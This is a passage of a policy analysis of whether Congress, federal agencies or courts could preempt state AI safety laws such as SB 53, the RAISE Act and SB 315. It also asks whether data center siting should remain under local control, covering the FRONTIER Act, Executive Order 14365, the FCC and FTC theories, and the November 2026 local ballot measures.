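- audits and other outside checks of how a developer manages those risks
- reports to governments about safety incidents

A state may not "adopt or enforce" any requirement on these subjects that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers". This clause, unlike the June one, does not expire.

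The three state laws consist largely of duties on these subjects, so whether they survive depends on what "new" means. If it means later in time, California, New York and Illinois would keep the duties they had already enacted, but no state could add any. The change in wording since June supports this reading. The sponsors' draft barred states from letting existing duties "continue in effect", and pipeline law bars them from letting their standards "continue in force", but section 9 has neither phrase. A court could reasonably infer that Congress had decided to leave existing laws alone.

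"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case existing state laws would be preempted wherever they required something the federal act did not. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports this reading, because it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws the clause is "aimed at". So does the sponsors' stated purpose of removing the patchwork of state laws, since leaving three sets of state duties in force would hardly do that. It would also be odd if Ohio could not copy a California rule that California could still enforce.

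The text fits the first reading a little better, because "new" ordinarily means recent and the drafters dropped the phrase that would have settled the matter. But a developer that California sued would have a respectable defense, and the dispute could take years to reach a final ruling. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a date or listing the three laws.

Even if the state laws survived, they would be partly frozen. New York's law allows its regulators to write rules, and a rule issued after the federal act could count as a new obligation. It is less clear whether the Illinois audit duty would count as new. The state enacted it in 2026, but no company has to comply until 2028, and section 9 does not specify whether an obligation is new when a state passes it or when it first binds someone.

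### What the FRONTIER Act would save

The savings clause in section 9 would still let states apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems, protect minors, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. It would not preserve the core of SB 53, because that law singles out developers.

Some of the state safety laws would survive for a different reason. Section 9 lists disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but it does not mention whistleblower protection, which California and Illinois both require, or the duty to follow a published framework.

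The list also leaves out safety requirements themselves. A state that ordered developers to test a model for weapons knowledge before release, or to be able to shut it down, would not obviously be requiring a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. On its face, the bill stops a state from requiring a developer to describe its safeguards but not from requiring it to have them. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a uniform safety standard, but it may be deliberate, since Trahan's summary says that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". A developer could still argue, as in *Geier*, that a strict state safety rule obstructs the federal scheme.

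The June draft preserved "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", which would have protected injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act has no such sentence. Ordinary negligence law probably counts as a general law, so most suits against developers should survive, but the bill's wording is less protective than the sentence in the Pipeline Safety Act. The bill limits suits against the licensed verifiers, who could be liable for a catastrophe only if someone proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

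Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. Purser singled out the act's narrower preemption clause and its auditing provisions, but still wanted improvements to the text.

### What states would get in return

States would gain a role in enforcing the federal law. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' confidential incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Every state would have this option, including the 47 that have no AI safety law.

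Federal cases would take priority over state ones. If the U.S. Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violation while that case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and settle it for a small sum, leaving the state unable to pursue its own case. The administration would have to do this in public, which offers some protection.

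States would also benefit from a kind of outside check that none of them requires today. The Illinois audit checks whether a company is complying with its obligations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The requirement would apply only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its review would include models that the company uses only internally.

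This duty would never begin if the Commerce Department never licensed a verifier. It starts one year after the department first licenses one with room to take on a client. The department must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. FERC's power over transmission lines failed in much the same way, because it depended on another department designating a corridor.

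The most powerful addition is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison. The three state laws contain nothing comparable. But no state could trigger an order or make the Secretary issue one, and the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

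### The provisions side by side

The table compares the two House texts with the state laws. "Mixed" means a provision is stricter in some cases and weaker in others.

| Provision | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Equal | Mixed: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
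| Published risk framework | All three states | Equal | Equal, and stricter if federal rules add to the required contents |
| Report on each new model | All three states | Equal | Equal |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Equal to California, weaker than the others: 15 days | Stricter than California, equal to the others: 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Some kinds count only if they cause harm; includes a model deceiving its developer | Mixed: no harm needed, but deception left out | Stricter: stolen models count without harm, and deception is included |
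| Compliance audit | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Stricter: every six months | Equal to Illinois, stricter than the others: yearly |
| Outside judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Stricter: large developers | Stricter: very large developers only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | Mixed: $1 million per violation per day | Mixed: $1 million per violation per day |
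| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous internal channel in California and Illinois | Weaker than those two: protection only | Weaker: nothing federal, though state rules probably survive |
| Ownership filings | New York and Illinois | Weaker: none | Equal to those two, stricter than California |
| Power to halt a model | None | Equal: none | Stricter: emergency orders |

On paper, the FRONTIER Act is at least as strict as state laws in most respects, and it is generally stricter than the June draft. The two largest changes from that draft are the 72-hour deadline and the emergency orders. The Act is somewhat less strict on audits, since the June draft would have had licensed organizations audit every large developer twice a year.

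The result on penalties is "mixed" because the comparison depends on how long a violation lasts. A developer that published its framework ten days late could owe up to $10 million under either federal text. For a second violation that lasted one day, a developer could owe $3 million in New York and $1 million federally. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the June draft's penalties might be weaker overall, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million per day.

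Compared with state laws, the new test for a large developer would also add some companies and drop others. It would cover a startup with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending, which no state treats as large. It would exclude a company that earned $600 million last year but spent $800 million on AI over three years. State law requires that company to publish a framework, but the FRONTIER Act would impose only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. If section 9 displaced existing state laws, no state could require such a company to publish a framework.

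The bill makes such gaps easier to widen than to close, because the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. It must review them every two years. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it. States could probably still require disclosures and audits for smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. But its ban on state incident reporting covers any AI model.

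As in June, the federal duties would start later than the preemption. Frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until a year after enactment, and the system for receiving incident reports could take 180 days to set up. The delay matters only if section 9 reaches existing laws, in which case California would lose a working reporting system before the federal one opened.

### The November outlines and the next Congress

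The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of September. That month Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, and news outlets also reported on a Senate draft. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to a law. By the end of September, only a "relatively toothless measure" on AI's electricity costs looked plausible before the election, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

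After the election, the proposals became more favorable to state regulation. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The update is meant to set an explicit floor, so all three state laws would stand and any state could go further. If the update keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, developers would have to meet it everywhere, making California's 15-day deadline irrelevant in practice. Companies would lose the main benefit the July bill offered them, a guarantee that no state could require more.

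Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, released their own outline, the SAFE AI Act, that month. An outline is a poor guide to preemption, since even the text of the July bill left it unclear whether the three state laws named as targets in its summary would survive.

H.R. 9925 will die unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to control both chambers in the next Congress, and suggests that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. This improves the chances of a federal floor but does not make one likely, because a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then the signature of President Trump, who wants a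 single standard in place of state rules.

Delay favors the states because the RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect two days before the new Congress begins. Any preemption bill the new Congress passes will have to address three state laws in force instead of one.

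## Can agencies or courts override state AI laws before Congress acts?

Federal agencies probably cannot override most state AI laws under current statutes. A court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, but only one law at a time. The Trump administration has tried using both agencies and courts since December 2025. A state can also change a challenged law before any judge rules. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court, although it had other reasons to do so.

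### What Executive Order 14365 tells agencies to do

President Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, after Congress failed to preempt state AI laws that year. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objected to "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order directs the president's own officials but does not preempt state law, so an agency can override state AI laws only by using power Congress has already given it.

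The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The first argument is harder to win than it sounds. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, even those raised in other states. The second requires a federal regulation on the same subject, and no binding federal rule covers catastrophic risks from AI models.

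The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category threatens state AI safety laws more, because they consist largely of duties to publish and report.

Commerce also had to cut listed states off from "non-deployment" funds in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program, which subsidizes internet lines in poorly served places. These funds pay for things other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasted.

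These funding conditions avoid the preemption question because the state law stays valid, but the state loses federal money if it keeps the law. States could argue that only Congress may attach such conditions to money it has appropriated. The order limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows.

The last two agency tasks went to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90-day deadline runs from the day Commerce publishes its list, so a late list would delay the FCC too. The FTC was to explain when the ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FCC standard would weaken SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 more than the FTC's explanation would,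 if the FCC has the power to issue such a standard.

### Four telecom cases on agency power

The FCC has spent two decades in disputes over whether it can override state laws on internet and phone service. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, Spiwak reviews those cases and concludes that an FCC attempt to preempt state AI laws would very likely fail. His conclusion is more credible because he wants Congress to preempt those laws.

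In the first case, Missouri barred its cities from selling telecommunications service. The cities asked the FCC to preempt the state law under section 253, which protects the ability of "any entity" to provide such service. The FCC said it had no power to do so, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). It held that Congress must be clear when it intends federal law to limit a state's control over its own cities, and that "any entity" was not clear enough. The Court also worried that, under preemption, a state that had once let its cities sell service could never reverse that decision.

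In 2015 the FCC tried again with a different provision, section 706 of the 1996 Act, which requires it to promote broadband by removing "barriers to infrastructure investment". The FCC overrode a Tennessee law that confined Chattanooga's public broadband provider to its existing territory, and North Carolina restrictions on a similar provider in the city of Wilson. It argued that these states had already chosen to allow city broadband and were now merely regulating it. In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit rejected that distinction and reversed the order because section 706 contained no clear statement either. The court did not decide whether section 706 gives the FCC any power to preempt.

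Neither decision helps a state much in a dispute over AI, because both protect a state's control over its own cities, whereas state AI laws regulate private companies. The two later cases are closer to an AI dispute.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) concerned the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The FCC repealed the rules by reclassifying broadband from a telecommunications service, which it may regulate heavily under Title II of the Communications Act, to an "information service" under Title I, which gives it almost no regulatory power. It also barred states from imposing the rules it had just repealed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but threw out the ban on state rules, because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to support one. The court wrote that "agency officials cannot invest themselves with power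 that Congress has not conferred".

Two state laws then survived challenges from internet providers. California enacted a net neutrality law in 2018 in response to the FCC's repeal, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2022. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld a New York law requiring internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month. The FCC could not set broadband rates under Title I, so it could not stop New York from setting them.

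An agency without power to regulate a subject generally lacks power to preempt state rules on it. But an agency that does have that power can often preempt state rules without express permission from Congress, as federal car-safety rules did in *Geier*. A deliberate decision not to regulate can also preempt state rules. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that such a decision may have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". In *Mozilla*, the court rejected only the FCC's blanket ban on state rules, and left the FCC free to argue later that a particular state law undermined the surviving parts of its order.

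### Whether the FCC has any power over AI

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has claimed some authority under section 253, saying the FCC can step in when a state or local law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". But as Public Knowledge notes, the statute protects "telecommunications service", which an AI model does not provide.

A chatbot looks more like an information service, which would already put it under Title I, but Public Knowledge doubts that it qualifies. The statute defines an information service as one offered "via telecommunications", and the Sixth Circuit has held that broadband is itself an information service. On that reading, a chatbot that people reach over broadband is not offered via telecommunications, so it falls outside the definition.

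The FCC also has "ancillary" authority over matters closely tied to something Congress told it to regulate. In a case about copy protection in television equipment, the D.C. Circuit held that this authority does not cover what happens before or after a transmission. State AI safety laws mostly concern how a company trains, tests and manages a model, which is even further removed from sending a signal.

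In 2025, the FCC put forward an inquiry about wired networks, not a rule on AI. In the draft, the FCC asked how far broadband is "comingled" with telecommunications services, because it has more power over a network that carries both. The wireline rules it proposed in June 2026 deal with permits and fees for laying lines. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to propose a separate AI standard, take public comments and hold a final vote before a court reviewed it.

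The best argument for the FCC comes from Judge Stephen Williams's dissent in *Mozilla*. Congress had let the FCC choose between heavy and light regulation of broadband. Williams thought it made no sense to assume that Congress would protect only heavy regulation from state interference. On that assumption, any state could undo an FCC decision that an industry would do best with few rules.

In 2018 the Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota from regulating an internet phone service, reasoning that federal policy is to leave information services unregulated and that states may not undercut it. If AI models were information services, federal policy would preempt SB 53 and every other state AI law under that reasoning. The FCC could also cite a 1996 provision declaring that the internet and other interactive computer services should be "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

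But Williams's argument is weaker for AI than it was for broadband. He stressed that the FCC could have put broadband back under Title II at any time, so its decision to regulate lightly was a choice between two regimes. Congress has never given the FCC such a choice about AI. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, also questioned the Eighth Circuit's approach in 2019, when the Supreme Court declined to review the Minnesota case. He doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating is "Law" under the Supremacy Clause, according to Spiwak. California and New York, two of the three states with AI safety laws, are in the Ninth and Second Circuits, which have both followed *Mozilla*'s reasoning.

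### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC has a stronger case than the FCC for overriding state AI laws, because its power over deceptive practices already covers AI companies. The rule from *Mozilla* therefore does not defeat its case. But the FTC would have difficulty showing that state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deception.

The FTC set out its theory in the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 7, almost four months after the president's deadline. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect that a system will try to give the best output it can, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal misleads them and violates section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the proposal, ordinary mistakes by the system are not violations, and obeying a state law is no defense. When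 the FTC announced the proposal, it said that a state law requiring deception is "impliedly preempted".

Colorado's revised AI law is the main example. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law may allow developers to be held liable when their customers use AI in ways that discriminate, and the FTC seems concerned that developers would skew outputs to protect themselves.

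The theory has a gap, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by disclosing what its model aims to do. The disclosure must be prominent and lasting, so a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Still, a developer could comply with both federal and Colorado law by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling users that it had done so. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also object in a joint comment, *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

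The FTC could still argue that such a law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might say Colorado's law pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That could be true of some laws, but the FTC would have to prove it about a particular law, and a court would have to accept the agency's broad definition of deception.

A further problem is that a policy statement does not bind anyone. The three groups compare this one with the FCC's 2005 policy statement on internet freedom. The FCC later tried to enforce those principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit wrote that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy" and threw out the order.

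The only case the FTC cites on preemption is *Schneidewind*, the Michigan gas pipeline case. That ruling depended on comprehensive federal control of interstate pipelines, and the FTC Act establishes no comparable control over AI. The FTC may have cited the case only for its general definition of a conflict. If so, it has offered no precedent for treating a broad ban on deception as an override of state technology laws.

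Groups with quite different politics doubt the FTC's power. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) took the side of the technology policy group TechFreedom months before the proposal appeared, and EPIC (2026) told the FTC in July that the agency lacks authority to preempt state laws.

Even if the theory succeeded against Colorado, it would have little effect on the three state AI safety laws. Requiring developers to publish a risk framework or report incidents gives people more accurate information about a model. The laws don't specify how a model must answer. A developer that trains its model to refuse help with a biological weapon does steer the output away from what a user asked for, but a published framework makes that steering easier to discover.

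### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado passed its original AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive US statute on algorithmic discrimination. The law required developers to disclose information and reduce risks when their systems helped decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. It became the administration's first target in court, although it is not an AI safety law in the sense that SB 53 is.

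xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The Justice Department (2026) based its claim on the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That claim has no obvious counterpart against SB 53, which contains no such rules.

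The same day, the challengers and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might change the law. On April 27, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court ruled on a request from xAI to block it (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). xAI had not yet filed that request.

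On May 14, SB 26-189 replaced the 2024 law, which was due to take effect on June 30. Companies now have until January 1, 2027, to comply, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law mainly requires developers to supply documentation and businesses to notify people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them.

The timing suggests the lawsuit mattered. When the Justice Department stepped in, nobody had introduced a bill to make the changes, and the replacement was complete less than three weeks later. But StateScoop reports that pressure to change the law began well before the suit. Technology companies had criticized the law's cost, and in August 2025 legislators had already delayed its start from February to June so they could revise it. Governor Jared Polis had supported the delay and set up a working group,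 which produced a new draft in March, the month before xAI sued. The legislative session was also due to end in mid-May, so legislators faced a deadline regardless of the suit.

Colorado would therefore probably have narrowed its law without the lawsuit, though perhaps not as quickly or as much. Weiser's position mattered too, because legal pressure works best on a state whose own officials want a reason not to enforce its law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described him as already skeptical of the law and suggested that he might decline to enforce it to "mollify the federal government".

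The pause in enforcement is easier to attribute to the lawsuit. It was still in place in October, while the suit continued and Colorado prepared a hearing on rules for the new law (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If the pause lasts into January, companies will have a new law to follow but little immediate reason to fear penalties, even though no judge has found either version unlawful.

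Less than two months after the rewrite, the FTC suggested that federal law might preempt even the narrower version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). That gives other states less reason to weaken their laws in the hope of avoiding a federal challenge.

On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image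 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed, but its case rests on the First Amendment, so the appeal is unlikely to settle whether any federal statute or agency can preempt a state AI law.

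## Does the siting record apply more directly to data centers?

The siting record applies more directly to data centers, because the disputes over them are mostly about where they go. AI companies use the largest of these server facilities to train and run their models. Neighbors live with the noise and the demand for water and power, while the people who use the models live all over the country. A state AI safety law doesn't put this kind of burden on people near a particular site. Ostrow's worry about cell towers and waste sites therefore fits data centers well, since nobody would get the computing if every town refused to host one.

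Data centers differ from pipelines and power lines in two ways that weaken the case for a federal override. A data center occupies a single site, which the developer can usually buy from a willing seller, so it rarely needs eminent domain. It can also go in many places, so a developer that one county turns away can try another. A single refusal therefore does less harm to the country than a refusal in the middle of a pipeline route. The case for an override gets stronger only if so many places refuse that developers run short of good sites.

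### Who decides today

Local governments, rather than any federal agency, decide through zoning whether a data center may go on private land. State utility commissions set the terms on which utilities sell it power, and state agencies issue many of the environmental permits. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that in some states an energy commission also decides where large users may connect to the grid, which gives it indirect control over location.

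States have mostly tried to attract data centers, and 38 offer tax incentives. Some have overridden their own localities. West Virginia bars counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way", which goes further than any federal limit on local control of cell towers. Other states require cities to process permits faster or limit the grounds on which cities can refuse them.

In 2026 many states changed direction. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a temporary halt to construction of new data centers. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a similar pause, but only because it did not exempt one project that already had approval. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of the latest bills on data centers offered or increased incentives, down from about 32% in a review a year earlier. Some local officials still want data centers.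 In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center despite protests.

### The votes of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that about a third asked voters to allow or support data centers.

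| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month pause on construction | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other steps toward a data center | 6 | Failed |
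| Extra review of some developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

The result is lopsided, but it is weaker evidence of national opposition than it sounds. Nine of the votes were only advisory. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Still, opposition extends beyond a few towns. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and opponents had won all six of the earlier local votes that Bonatesta counts.

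Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that a Newsweek analysis found the members of Congress who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Republicans lost heavily in that election for many reasons, so data centers may explain only part of the pattern. Nervous legislators may still act on it before anyone studies it more carefully.

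Estimates of the cost to developers are rough. The Regulatory Review reports that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner gives a total of more than $160 billion since 2024. Both totals combine blocked and delayed projects, and a developer that lost one site may have built on another. The totals show that opposition is expensive, but they don't measure how much less computing capacity the country has because of it.

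### What federal policy leaves to the states

Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, told White House officials to draft a bill preempting many of those laws. According to the text in the Federal Register, the bill was not to preempt state laws on data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The order does not define that exception. In *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, treats it as a plan to preempt state and local permitting. The protection for data center laws also applies only to the draft bill. The Regulatory Review cites a complaint by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that the order's section on withholding federal funds has no similar exemption.

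The White House's March 2026 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* was more favorable to local control. It left state zoning of data centers in place and made no exception for overriding state permits. It did ask Congress to speed up federal permits, mainly so that developers could generate their own power.

Under the framework, states would keep their siting authority over data centers but lose much of their safety authority over the models trained inside them. Neither authority can substitute for the other. A developer subject to California's SB 53 must publish the same risk framework whether it trains a model in Ohio or Nevada, and a federal permit that overruled a zoning board would not make the model any safer. A town that blocks a data center gains no say over what the company trains elsewhere. AI Now argues that the two kinds of regulation go "hand in hand", but they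 are linked more by political alliance than by law.

### Federal land and the electric grid

Building on federal land does take siting decisions away from local governments. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for large data centers and related projects, and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases for them. The order does not displace zoning on private land, but zoning has much less force on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest, but assumed that the state could not apply its land-use plans there.

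Boulder City, Nevada, is the first test. *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the company Townsite Solar 2 asked the city for permission to build a data center on city land, then withdrew the request and turned to a nearby federal parcel. In October the federal government approved the project over the city's opposition (Nevada News and Views, *Boulder City Said No. The Feds Approved It Anyway*, 2026). One candidate for governor told Heatmap that the project was "an affront to local control". On November 3, the city's voters refused to allow data centers on a tract in the Eldorado Valley, but their vote cannot decide what happens on federal land.

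FERC's recent work on data centers leaves their siting and construction to the states, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting "large loads", such as data centers and factories, to the transmission grid. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for these users, including studies of which grid upgrades they require.

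FERC has been careful about the limits of its jurisdiction. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted. In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. PJM had proposed curtailing power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. In November PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Such changes could speed up construction as much as any zoning override, since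 a data center with a building permit still needs electricity.

Developers may also argue that existing federal law preempts some state limits. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* lists possible claims under the Telecommunications Act, among other statutes. Section 253 of that act looks like a poor fit, because a data center mostly provides computing, not telecommunications.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen local control. In June Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to protect towns from developers who sue after being refused (Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026)). In November two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Data Center Community Empowerment Act in the House, and the Senate already had a bipartisan version, according to Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan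 Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026).

### Whether to override local refusals

Supporters of federal siting appeal to national security and speed. Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, urged Congress to avoid "misguided panic" so that the United States can win the AI race (Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026)). In Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi makes the more practical argument that data centers are most likely to get help from the federal government. States that want more housing have overruled local zoning boards, he writes, but many states have joined the local crackdown on data centers. He cites the 1996 telecommunications law as a precedent for federal action.

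The security argument concerns how much computing capacity the country has and how soon it gets it, and no particular parcel of land is essential to that. The argument would justify a federal override if local refusals were holding down national capacity, but the available figures do not show that they are. That could change quickly, because each new ban pushes developers toward the places that remain open and gives residents there more reason to want a ban.

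Defenders of local control point to power bills, water and consent. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to leave permitting decisions to states and localities and to bar the president from overriding them with emergency powers. Water is a good reason for local control, because most data centers use thousands of gallons a day and some are in places already short of it.

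Power bills are a weaker reason. Customers of the same utility share many of its costs, so a town that refuses a data center may still help pay for one in the next county. State commissions can deal with this better than zoning boards, and at least 18 states have created special rate classes for large users, according to the Washington Examiner article. FERC also wants grid operators to collect a minimum contribution from the utilities and other customers that take transmission service for large loads, to reduce what everyone else pays.

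Even with cheaper power, residents may reasonably decide that a data center is a bad deal, particularly since a Brookings Institution report, cited by The Regulatory Review, found that data centers create fewer local jobs than many of their promoters claim. But local control does not guarantee that a project has residents' consent, as the protesters in Box Elder County found.

### Which siting model would fit

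Deadlines on local decisions, which Congress used for cell towers, fit data centers best because the developer can usually build elsewhere. *State Intervention in Local Zoning* (de Boer, 2026) proposes something similar at the state level, with required procedures and objective standards instead of a full override. Such rules would help a developer who had waited a year for a decision on an application.

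Limits like those on local cell tower decisions would do little about a ban on data centers. A wireless carrier can point to the coverage gap that a refusal leaves, but a data center may serve customers a thousand miles away, so one town's ban leaves no comparable gap. Congress would have to forbid the bans directly. It would also have to address referendums, since one court has held that the tower limits do not apply when voters must approve a project. Grove City, Ohio, adopted a voter-approval rule on November 3 for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

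Towns accepted many cell towers under the 1996 law without a revolt on this scale, but their residents wanted better cell signal. Chatbots work no better for people who live beside a data center.

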